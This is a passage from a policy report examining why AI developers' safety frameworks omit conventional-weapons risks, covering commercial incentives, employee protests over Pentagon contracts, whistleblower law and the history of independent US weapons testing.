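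Companies have few procedures for adding a risk domain that their safety frameworks omit. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already identified, and tended to work from fixed categories such as CBRN and cyberattacks.

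This explanation has two weaknesses. First, companies don't need a special procedure to identify a risk as obvious as conventional weapons, especially if they have a contract to improve "military advantage". Second, the consensus isn't independent of commercial interests. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include six of the eight companies in the table. Its members have a say in which research gets attention, so a commercial motive could influence thresholds through the consensus, even if nobody mentioned it when discussing them.

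### What a threshold would cost

A conventional-weapons threshold could require a developer to restrict skills it is trying to sell. If the developer tested those skills and found them dangerous when used by others, it would have to restrict the model. It would also have created a written record that its product helps people make weapons, which journalists, courts and foreign governments would want to read. A company that never tests avoids both problems, which is why not testing did best in the payoff model.

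The safeguards can be expensive. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring in summer 2026 as its Astra model neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and the new system has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If a developer spent $10 billion a year on computing for the affected models, a 20% overhead would cost it $2 billion a year, ten times the ceiling of its Pentagon contract.

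Most of the cost of a conventional-weapons threshold would fall on the developer's commercial business, because the Pentagon would probably count as a trusted customer and could keep buying. So if developers omit these thresholds for financial reasons, they are probably protecting commercial revenue rather than defence revenue.

Cybersecurity is the main difficulty for the commercial explanation, because OpenAI sells GPT-6 Cyber and still has thresholds for cyber capabilities. One possible reply is that OpenAI adopted those thresholds before it had cyber products, and that deleting a threshold is much more embarrassing than never writing one.

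### What the dates show

Safety frameworks lacked conventional-weapons thresholds before the Pentagon contracts of 2025, which suggests that those contracts did not cause the gap. Anthropic published its first policy on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI published a trial version of its policy on 18 December that year. Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024, according to the version list in its *Frontier safety*. The Pentagon announced OpenAI's $200 million contract in June 2025 and contracts for Anthropic, Google and xAI in July.

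OpenAI still banned military use of its products when it wrote the trial version of its safety framework, but it dropped the ban the following month, so some of its managers may already have been thinking about military customers. There is no similar overlap in timing for Anthropic.

The dates are less helpful for the older companies. In December 2022, the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share cloud computing contracts worth up to $9 billion. The three cloud companies in the table therefore had a large military customer before they had safety frameworks. But the contracts were for general computing services, and a threshold for AI models would have put little of that income at risk at the time.

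Money could still explain why the gap has lasted, because the companies have had many chances to close it and have shown that they can change which risks they track. Google's first framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. By September 2025, two months after its Pentagon contract, Google had widened biosecurity to all CBRN weapons and added harmful manipulation. OpenAI has added one domain and removed another. It used to rate models on persuasion, as Coggins and colleagues note of o1, but stopped tracking it in 2025.

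Google may have made its additions for legal reasons. The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires every signatory to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Google's list two months later included versions of all four. If companies add a domain when an official document requires it, they may have left out conventional weapons simply because no official document mentions them. But Google could have been planning the change anyway.

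Anthropic provides the most direct test. It lost its Pentagon contracts in March 2026, which largely removed defence revenue as a possible reason for not testing weapons development. It issued four new versions of its policy between April and July, but the July version still limits the tests to AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons among the policy's recent changes.

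This is only moderate evidence against defence revenue as the explanation. Four months is a short time to invent tests for a new domain. Anthropic also still wanted the government's goodwill and kept some government customers. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* includes a headline about Anthropic's expanded deal with the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies.

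### Do companies with more defence business omit more?

All eight companies lack a conventional-weapons threshold, so comparing them shows very little about whether commercial incentives explain its absence. SpaceX, which owns xAI, gets about a fifth of its revenue from the US government, while Anthropic gets less than 1%. If government revenue were the main cause, xAI's and Anthropic's frameworks would probably differ more than they do.

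Anthropic's safety framework names weapons development and xAI's does not, a slight difference in the direction that the commercial explanation predicts. But Anthropic also had the highest overall score in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, 34% against a median of 18%, so it may simply write fuller policies. Stelling and colleagues also found the same reliance on CBRN and cyber categories across twelve companies, some of which are much smaller than Microsoft or SpaceX and have much less to sell to militaries.

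The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) offers a better comparison because it comes from a body that sells nothing. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Its chapters on malicious use cover criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks, but no chapter is about conventional weapons. The independent writing team had full control of the content and chose in 2026 to narrow the report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

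The EU code's list of named risks also omits conventional weapons, although the code tells companies to look for other risks. The AI Act, on which the code is based, excludes systems used only for military purposes. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets a far lower threshold for catastrophe than OpenAI does, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A large bomb can exceed that, but the law's provision on models helping someone make a weapon covers only CBRN weapons. So even legislators who set a low threshold for severity and had nothing to sell left conventional weapons out.

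The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) is more open about its limits. It calls military applications "an important part of AI safety governance" but sets them aside "in keeping with its research focus", without explaining why it focused on civilian uses. Companies including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent contributed to the report or belong to the programme behind it, so it is not independent of commercial interests. Excluding military settings is also different from ignoring a criminal who wants to build a bomb.

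These documents make the commercial explanation less necessary, since at least some of the people who wrote them left out conventional weapons for reasons other than revenue. But the documents are not independent of the companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the *International AI Safety Report*, and the laws in California and Europe grew partly out of company policies. If companies originally left out conventional weapons for commercial reasons, the omission could have carried over into the later documents.

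Governments have their own reason to avoid the subject. They buy weapons, and may not want an international panel or a regulator to examine how AI improves them. This is also a conflict of interest, or at least a clash of duties, and it would keep conventional-weapons thresholds out of safety frameworks even if no AI company earned anything from defence.

Some researchers with no commercial stake did notice the problem. The MIT repository includes lethal autonomous weapons because earlier academic work had described the risk, and Coggins and colleagues criticised OpenAI for not testing for it. So by 2025 at the latest, a developer that read the research on its own framework would have known that researchers had raised the question.

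### Which documents would settle it

Habit and the early work of biosecurity and cyber researchers best explain how the gap arose, because they fit both the dates and the similar gaps elsewhere. The argument that conventional weapons cause less severe harm holds for single attacks but not for long campaigns, and the claim that models add little remains untested. Secrecy and arms control explain the least, because they apply just as much to domains that the companies do cover. Commercial revenue is a plausible reason for leaving the gap open after 2025, but there is no public evidence that a developer rejected a conventional-weapons threshold because of lost revenue.

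OpenAI's internal records could support or weaken the commercial explanation. Its Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models for each tracked risk and receives regular reviews of the research categories. If conventional weapons never appear in the group's minutes, habit is the likely explanation. If the minutes include an estimate of how many people an AI-assisted drone campaign could kill, and a decision that the number was too low to justify a threshold, then the severity argument was not made up afterwards.

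Drafts would be even more useful, because they show what someone removed. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, and in September it was still applying the existing one to Astra. If an early draft of the new version included guided weapons, and the entry disappeared after a comment from the team that sells to governments, that would be strong evidence of a commercial motive, particularly if nobody had recorded a technical objection. A deletion after a comment from a weapons engineer would be evidence against that motive. At Anthropic, the relevant drafts are those behind the decision to list weapons development but, "for now", to test only AI research.

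The US government may have directly influenced developers' lists of tracked risks. OpenAI says it considers feedback from "the U.S. government and its partners" when deciding which risks to track. Letters or meeting notes would show whether Pentagon officials ever asked for a conventional-weapons threshold, opposed one, or had no opinion. They could well have asked for one, to keep an enemy from getting the same help with weapons that the US military gets.

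The most revealing comparison would be between the companies' safety frameworks and the risk forecasts that the four companies agreed to give the Pentagon. The forecasts may already describe what future models could do for a hostile army's drones or missiles. If a company sent the Pentagon such a warning while its safety team was leaving conventional weapons out of a new framework, the company could not plausibly claim not to have considered them.

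## Can employee protest act as a check?

Some employees can read the internal drafts and minutes that could show why a developer left a danger out of its safety framework. An employee who thinks revenue has distorted a judgment can object, tell outsiders or resign. Staff at Google and OpenAI have protested over military work several times since 2018, but they have usually objected to a contract or a use of the technology.

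### Why a company might listen to its staff

AI researchers see what a model can do before customers or regulators do. In April 2026, about 600 Google employees gave this as a reason for speaking out in a letter to the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They felt that their "proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its most dangerous uses, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026).

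Researchers are also costly to replace. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that Google DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and that its managers worry about people leaving. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety there until June 2026, thought only a few of his colleagues had this kind of power. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), he guesses that Google would not care if 100 ordinary engineers quit, but that ten who were hard to replace, or perhaps only one, could change its mind.

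A company that cared only about money would give in to its staff when:

cost of losing staff > profit from the contract + cost of angering the government

In 2018, Google probably had little to fear from angering the government. By 2026, Anthropic was telling a court that its dispute with the Pentagon could cost it billions of dollars. Staff at other companies therefore had to threaten a much larger loss to get the same result as Google's staff.

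Most staff also can't see classified work, so they can't object to what it involves. The Los Angeles Times reported that the April signatories warned that harmful uses might occur without their knowledge. Google itself would see little more, because it cannot monitor its AI on classified networks cut off from the outside world, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. The few employees with security clearances may see more, but they are not free to talk about it.

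Many employees also own shares in the company. A hypothetical engineer holds $2 million of shares in a developer worth $1 trillion. A $200 million Pentagon contract adds at most $400 to the value of those shares, even if all the money is profit. If a safety finding delays a release and the company loses 2% of its value, the engineer loses $40,000. Shares therefore give staff little reason to support a defence contract, but a much stronger reason to hope that a model scores below the threshold that would delay its release.

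Finally, a company can fire employees who protest. In 2024, Google fired US employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's $1.2 billion cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. But the firings also drew attention to the contract. Sofia Liguori, an engineer at DeepMind in London, first learned of it from news of the firings, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. She later joined the campaign against the contract and helped organise a demonstration outside DeepMind's office in February 2026.

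### Project Maven

The protesters' clearest and oldest success concerned Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Google was one of its suppliers. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter in April 2018 asking Pichai to end the company's involvement. They also wanted a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. A dozen employees resigned, and more than 1,000 academics signed a second petition.

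On 1 June, a Google executive told staff that the company would not renew the contract. The protesters had asked Google to cancel it immediately, but work continued until the 18-month contract ended in March 2019, as The Intercept (2018) reported. Google made no promise at that point to refuse other military AI contracts.

Six days later, Google published a set of AI principles. It pledged not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or for surveillance that violates international norms, but said it would keep working with armed forces in other ways. The protesters had wanted more, but according to Turner, the principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract later that year. Google kept the pledge on weapons until February 2025.

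The Pentagon continued Maven without Google, so the protesters kept their own employer out of the work for some years but did not stop it. According to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026), military users of Palantir's Maven Smart System were reportedly using Claude to propose targets in Iran by March 2026.

In March 2026, the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after staff protests, and that others feared it would back out again. A customer with that worry can buy from companies whose employees protest less.

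### The protests of 2026

When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February 2026, staff at Anthropic's competitors feared that their own companies would accept the terms it had refused. Turner and a few friends wrote a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and collected about 250 signatures in a day or two. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* mentions a letter to Dean with more than 100 signatures, probably an earlier count of the same petition. The signatories wanted Google to rule out surveillance of American citizens and autonomous weapons without human oversight.

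Staff at Google and OpenAI also published a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking the leaders of both companies to keep refusing those two uses. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported over 450 signatures on an early version, almost 400 of them from Google. By 10 March, Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900. By asking both companies to refuse together, the signatories addressed a weakness of the Maven protest, which was that another supplier could take over the work.

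OpenAI had already signed an agreement with the Pentagon, which it announced on 27 February, hours after Anthropic's deadline passed. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on hardware and robotics, resigned over the controversy. At a staff meeting that week, chief executive Sam Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions."

Google's leaders took longer. Turner says senior managers kept assuring him that they would never accept an "all lawful use" deal. He had written a 25-page proposal for a counteroffer, with contract language and a seven-member body to review sensitive contracts. The body could not block a contract, but a yearly report to the company's AI staff would disclose any cases where managers overrode its advice. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. As far as Turner knows,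 they never did.

On 27 April, more than 600 employees asked Pichai to reject classified military work altogether, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. That same week, the press reported that Google had signed the deal. Google had not announced it to its staff, so Turner found out late at night from a group chat.

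Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that the letter later gathered about 1,000 signatures. That is a quarter of the Maven total, at a company that has roughly doubled in size since. One DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the letter or the deal. Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, said the company had learned from that protest and shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which makes it harder for staff to organise. Layoffs across the industry have also made people more cautious.

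DeepMind's London staff then tried to form a union. In May, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members who voted at DeepMind backed the bid, but the wider staff did not vote (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). The organisers want Google to end military use of its AI by the US and Israel and restore its old weapons pledge. They also want an independent ethics body and the right for individuals to refuse work on moral grounds.

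Google did not recognise the union voluntarily. On 12 November, two unions asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee, which handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google says it has acted in good faith. Steinhorn reports that it also argues a union could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. If Google is right, staff could win the ballot and still have no formal say over military contracts.

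Three DeepMind researchers have resigned over the company's military work since the deal: Turner in June, and Andreas Kirsch and Liguori in October. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori used sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after the deal became public. She had worked on routing electricity through power grids, so her departure did not directly affect the Pentagon. Dean, whom Turner had considered important enough to stop the deal by himself, left Google in August. Turner notes that no public information connects Dean's departure to the Pentagon.

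### What the protests changed

OpenAI did change its contract. On 2 March 2026, Altman announced new wording that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman argues that the word leaves a large gap, because the Pentagon could collect information on Americans as a by-product of another task and say it had not intended to.

Tillipman attributes the change to public pressure, including both the joint letter and a user boycott that helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store. Altman admitted the deal had been rushed. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much difference the staff made.

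A comparison with Google gives some reason to think customers mattered more than employees. Google had many more signatories on the joint letter than OpenAI did, but it faced no comparable boycott. It still signed an agreement, on terms that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence called "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Fortune that Google must remove technical safeguards if they block a lawful use the government wants. The comparison covers only two companies, though, and OpenAI also drew more attention because it signed hours after the government punished Anthropic.

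Google staff may have delayed Google's deal with the Pentagon. Dean and other researchers signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit, and Turner believes this slowed the negotiations by making the Pentagon doubt Google's commitment. The New York Times report gives his account some support, but Google signed the deal about six weeks later. Turner also says Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. He doesn't claim that protesters caused the withdrawal, which suggests that some internal checks work without a public campaign.

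### Has anyone challenged an uplift assessment?

No protest on the public record has challenged a developer's estimate of how much its model would help a hostile army or armed group. Every letter described above was about a contract or a use of the technology. Several researchers at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic resigned in 2026 over the dangers of AI in general rather than a particular test.

Two technical criticisms come close to challenging how developers judge military uplift. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune said Google offers general-purpose models, which are not "specifically trained or evaluated for such purposes" as surveillance and weapons. Kirsch said current models are "not robust enough" for military use, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. If he is right, a developer may be overstating how useful its model is to a professional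 army. But both men worried about what the Pentagon would do with an unreliable model, not about how much a reliable one would help the Pentagon's enemies.

Staff have practical reasons to protest against contracts rather than biased tests. Thousands of people can understand a sentence like "don't build weapons" and sign it within a day. An employee who suspects that testers chose last month's chatbots as a baseline to make uplift look small has a more complicated complaint, and perhaps only a few dozen colleagues have seen enough of the test to judge it. Those colleagues would also have to accuse their own team.

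Even a successful protest against defence work would leave most of the conflict of interest in place. If staff forced the developer in the payoff model to drop every military contract, its $2 billion of commercial income would still give it a reason to understate uplift.

### Protection for staff who report risks

An employee with evidence of a distorted assessment might prefer to tell a regulator, but DeepMind's contracts in Britain have discouraged even ordinary criticism. Some forbid staff to disparage the company for the rest of their lives, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag*. Liguori and Kirsch made the clause public in October 2026. Google then said it would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and removed the lifetime ban from new contracts. It had not changed existing contracts by early November, though Steinhorn reports that it is now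 looking to do so. The two researchers who resigned achieved more on the clause than the 600 signatories did on the Pentagon deal, perhaps because Google had so little to lose by conceding.

British law overrides such clauses in some cases. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a contract cannot stop a worker from making a "protected disclosure". The worker must reasonably believe the information is in the public interest and tends to show a specified kind of failure, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. A lenient baseline is not a crime and usually not a breach of duty, so an employee worried about uplift would have to argue that the baseline endangers people's safety. One employee doubted the clause was enforceable but feared it would still silence colleagues.

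California's frontier AI law protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. But the law's weapons provision leaves out conventional weapons, so it might not protect a tester who reported that a model would help a militia guide its drones. A separate US federal law bars defence contractors from punishing employees who report a substantial danger to public health or safety to certain recipients. These include members of Congress and inspectors general, the watchdogs inside government departments, but not journalists.

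Classification further limits employees' options. An American employee generally cannot give secret information to a journalist, or to an official without the right clearance, however serious the danger. The British Act does not protect people whose disclosure is itself a crime, as leaking official secrets can be. The lawful route in the United States is usually through an inspector general or a congressional committee that handles secrets. The Pentagon's inspector general is legally independent but belongs to the department that buys the models, and the public may never learn of the complaint.

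Secrecy should be less of an obstacle to employee protest over uplift assessments than over military operations, since developers run most of their tests on their own models without using government secrets. That could change if they start using the test problems that the Pentagon may supply under its contracts. An employee who thought the company had misread the results might then be unable to explain why to anyone outside.

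### Should staff have a say in defence policy?

Many people think employees should not act as a check on military work. Voters choose the government that directs the armed forces, but they did not elect the employees of Google DeepMind, some of whom are not citizens of the country whose defence they would affect. The Pentagon accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. The same charge could apply more strongly to employees, who, unlike a company, are not legally responsible for its contracts.

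Cameron Chell, who runs the drone maker Draganfly, argues that adversaries are developing military AI as fast as they can, so it would be irresponsible for the United States to hold back. He says in *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* (Dennis, 2026) that he admires the protesters' position but that their high salaries allow them to hold it. Chell has his own interest in the matter because he sells drones for defence, but he could still be right about the adversaries.

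The objection is weakest against individuals, because someone who refuses to work on a weapon leaves the government free to hire someone else. When Google's staff protested, the Pentagon had at least seven other suppliers for its classified networks. The objection is stronger against a campaign like the joint letter. If staff at every leading developer made their companies refuse the same use, the Pentagon could not easily find a supplier, even if Congress had approved that use.

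But keeping staff out of the decision would not by itself make it democratic. Tillipman points out that companies and Pentagon officials now settle many of the rules on military AI in private contracts, with little public debate. She would leave these questions to Congress and the courts, either of which could overrule the protesters and would have a better claim to do so than a company's sales team.

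An employee can report a flawed uplift assessment without taking military decisions away from elected officials. If the employee tells a regulator that testers used a misleading baseline, officials still decide what the armed forces may buy and how they may fight, and they can base those decisions on a more accurate estimate of the danger.

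## What does independent weapons testing in the United States show?

Elected officials need someone to give them accurate estimates of danger, preferably someone with no stake in the product. In American weapons buying, a Pentagon official called the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation has had that job since 1983. The Director's office checks whether major new weapons work before the armed forces buy them in bulk.

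Before then, the service that wanted a weapon ran the weapon's operational tests and reported the results, often with the contractor's help. In an operational test, ordinary soldiers use a weapon under realistic conditions, while in a developmental test, which usually comes earlier, engineers check whether it meets its specifications. An army that had spent ten years on a vehicle and told Congress it needed thousands had a reason to choose an easy test, and the contractor stood to lose the production order if the vehicle failed. A clear day, a slow target or an expert crew could be enough to get a pass without anyone falsifying results.

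Congress created the testing office after a series of scandals, with the Senate voting 91–5 in favour. The scandals included those over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in the Vietnam War, and the Sergeant York air-defence gun, according to a letter to the Pentagon from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

### What the Director controls

Section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code creates the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The President appoints the Director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent and without regard to party. The President can dismiss the Director, but must tell Congress why. The Director and staff are independent of the officials who buy weapons, and have access to any Pentagon records they consider necessary.

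Section 4171, which was section 2399 until 2022, sets the rules for the tests. The services run their own tests, but they can't start operational testing of a major weapon until the Director has approved the plan and its funding in writing. The Director also decides how many of the weapons the service must buy for the tests. Afterwards, the Director reports whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is "effective and suitable for combat". Congress must receive exactly the same report as the Defense Secretary, who can attach comments but can't edit it. Until both have the report, the Pentagon can't move beyond "low-rate initial production", the small first batches that supply the tests and get the factory running.

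The law requires a report, but the report doesn't have to be favourable. A Defense Secretary can read that a weapon failed and still order it in large numbers. Revenue can distort three decisions: whether to test, how to interpret the result, and what to do about it. Congress took the first away from the services and gave the Director an independent say in the second. It left the third with the Pentagon but made sure that Congress would have the same information.

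The Director's reporting line to the Secretary is weaker than it used to be. The law once required the Director to report "directly, without intervening review or approval" to the Secretary. Congress deleted that sentence in 1993, according to the legislative notes in PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. The next year it gave the Director a right to communicate views directly to the Secretary without anyone's approval, which is useful but doesn't make the Secretary the Director's only boss.

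Congress did not restrict contractors' role in operational testing until 1986. Under the U.S. Code, a contractor's employees may not take part in the operational test of its weapon, and a company that helped develop the weapon may not help set the criteria for judging it. Employees who will operate or maintain the weapon in combat are exempt from the first ban, since a realistic test should include them. If the same rule applied to AI, OpenAI could argue that this exemption covers the engineers it agreed to place with military units.

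The law also specifies that an assessment based only on computer models, simulations or design documents doesn't count as an operational test.

### The Sergeant York

Ford Aerospace built the Sergeant York to protect tank columns from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. It had two 40-millimetre guns and a radar adapted from the F-16 fighter, mounted on an old tank chassis. At a demonstration for visiting officers in 1982, the guns reportedly swung towards the reviewing stand. Critics complained that the Army made the targets too easy, for example by fitting drones with reflectors that made them stand out on radar.

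The law creating the testing office took effect in November 1983, but the first Director, John Krings, started work only in 1985. In the decisive tests that year, soldiers used the gun in mock battles against aircraft and helicopters, and fired it at drones. Krings concluded that it did not protect friendly forces well enough and was out of action too often to be suitable for combat. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the programme that August, after the Army had spent about $1.8 billion.

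The office deserves only part of the credit for the cancellation, because Soviet helicopters had by then acquired missiles that outranged the gun. Even a reliable Sergeant York would have been less useful than the Army had hoped. But the Army had wanted to continue, and Weinberger had an assessment from someone who did not work for the Army.

Krings also found that the gun was an improvement on the Vulcan, the older gun that the Army wanted to replace. An assessor who measured uplift would therefore have reported a gain. The law instead requires an assessment of whether a weapon can do its job, which this gun would have failed. Since 2017, a service has also been allowed, but not required, to send Congress a comparison with older equipment.

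### The Bradley and live-fire testing

The Bradley is an armoured vehicle that carries infantry into battle, along with fuel, ammunition and anti-tank missiles. In the mid-1980s, the Army and James Burton, an Air Force colonel in the Defense Secretary's office, argued over how to test what an anti-tank weapon would do to the soldiers inside.

Burton wanted the Army to load Bradleys for combat and fire at them with the weapons Soviet troops would use. By his account, the Army's testers used weaker rockets, filled the fuel tanks with water and left out the live ammunition. He was a party to the dispute and later wrote a memoir about it, so his account is not neutral.

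The Army had a serious argument for testing parts separately. A loaded vehicle that burns out is expensive and may leave engineers with little evidence of what went wrong, whereas many shots at separate parts can provide data for a computer model to predict the effects of untested hits. But the worst danger to the crew came from fuel and ammunition catching fire, and engineers could learn little about this risk from tests without either.

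Under pressure from Congress, the Army then fired at loaded vehicles. The tests confirmed that a hit could set off what was inside, and the Army added armour, fitted liners to catch flying fragments and moved the stored ammunition.

Congress settled the argument about how to test in 1986 with a law on live-fire testing, now section 4172 of the U.S. Code. Testers must fire weapons that the vehicle is likely to meet in combat. The vehicle must be "configured for combat", which the law defines as carrying all the dangerous materials normally on board, including "all flammables and explosives". The tests must focus mainly on casualties among the people inside. The law also covers upgrades likely to significantly affect a vehicle's survival, so a service can't rely indefinitely on tests of an early version.

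The Secretary can waive the full test if it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. But the Secretary must certify this to Congress and explain how the Pentagon will assess the vehicle instead, so a service can no longer avoid the test without Congress knowing.

In both cases, the test conditions mattered more than the honesty of the people recording the results. Someone could have accurately measured every hit on a water-filled Bradley and still have misled the soldiers who would ride in it. AI developers have similar freedom when they choose the user and the baseline for an uplift test, and no law specifies either one.

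### Does testing delay weapons?

Services and contractors have long complained that the testing office slows them down and adds cost. They have some reason to complain, since each weapon's budget pays for its own tests. In 2015, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the office's oversight had caused few significant disputes and only limited increases in cost and delay. People often blame a test for the time it takes to fix a fault it found, even though the fault was already there.

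Delay can still cost lives. Suppose, to take an invented case, that a new radio jammer would save 5 soldiers a month and an operational test would take 6 months. Waiting for the test costs 30 lives. If there is a 20% chance that the jammer has a hidden fault that would kill 100 soldiers, and the test would find it, then skipping the test costs:

expected deaths = 0.20 × 100 = 20

On those figures, the Pentagon should skip the test. If the chance of a fault were 40%, the expected deaths would rise to 40 and the Pentagon should wait for the test. But nobody knows the chance before the test, and the service that wants the jammer will probably underestimate it.

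In November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). In other words, the Pentagon would accept more failures in buying weapons so that troops got new ones sooner.

Testers can also help save time. A tester who joins at the design stage can find a fault while it is still cheap to fix. Leading practice in product development is to involve testers early, test repeatedly and keep asking users for feedback. In December 2025, GAO found these practices largely missing from the Pentagon's rules for the programmes that account for most weapons spending. According to Warren's letter, the Pentagon had not acted on any of GAO's 13 recommendations by August 2026.

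### The cuts of 2025

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the testing office cut to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), says that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The memo also ended the office's contractor support within seven days and placed its senior leaders on leave.

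Published figures for the size of the cut differ because people counted different things.

| Measure | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Filled civilian posts before the cut, authorised posts after it | 106 | 30 | 72% |
| Civilian posts in GAO's breakdown by area | 89 | 30 | 66% |
| Civilian staff, by a defence official's count | 82 | 30 | 63% |
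| Civilian and military staff, by the same official's count | 94 | 45 | 52% |

The number of filled posts comes from Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), and the defence official's counts come from Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). By every measure, the office lost more than half its people. According to Warren's letter, its budget fell by almost 80%.

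The office has since regained some staff, but unevenly. It had 45 civilian posts in January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The programme that assesses cybersecurity was back to 9 of its original 10 posts, while the land warfare team had 5, down from 19.

The number of weapons programmes that the office oversees also fell, from 265 in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025. Some had finished testing, and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. The office decided that some no longer needed oversight, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it would have decided the same with a full staff. Even so, the load rose from about 2.1 programmes per authorised civilian post to about 3.8.

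Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the memo had stopped the work of the contractor that managed the database. The office lost the senior deputy directors whose rank was roughly equal to a two-star general's. A junior official can read the same data but will have a harder time telling a general that a new missile doesn't work.

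GAO's evidence is about the risk from the cuts, and it did not identify a faulty weapon that had reached troops because of them. Much of its account of the effects comes from the office's own staff, who have an interest in the office's size. But such a fault may take years to appear, and a smaller office is less likely to notice it.

The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argues that spending on faulty weapons will far exceed the savings. Another failure like the Sergeant York, which cost $1.8 billion, would cancel out six years of savings at $300 million a year, even before adjusting for inflation since 1985. Nobody has shown that the cuts will cause such a failure, and the Pentagon has not published the analysis behind its savings estimate.

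#### Why legal independence was not enough

Hegseth reduced the number of people who could do the office's work, but he didn't change any report or order the Director to approve a weapon. The law gave the office little protection against such a reduction. It required the Director to have "sufficient professional staff" but set no number, and the Secretary decided how much money to request.

Congress responded in December 2025 by requiring the Secretary to request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's duties and for outside research centres that help with testing. It also barred the Pentagon until September 2027 from cutting back seven testing programmes, including the one for cybersecurity, unless the Secretary first sends Congress a plan. But how much money is "enough" is still a matter of judgment, and GAO found in 2026 that the staff losses continued to limit what the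 office could oversee. The office had also missed the deadline for a report Congress had requested on the effects of the reorganisation.

The Pentagon can also avoid the office by buying weapons through a fast track called the middle tier of acquisition, which skips some of the usual steps. The law does not explicitly put these programmes under the Director, and in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110. Its staff worried that the services might choose the fast track to escape testing.

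On 30 July 2026, the office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted 25 years of its unclassified annual reports to people with a Pentagon identity card, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The department said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

That fear has some basis, because a model can search thousands of pages for one recurring fault much faster than a person can. But the reports had been public for years, so a serious adversary probably already has copies. The people who lose most are journalists, taxpayers and the soldiers' families.

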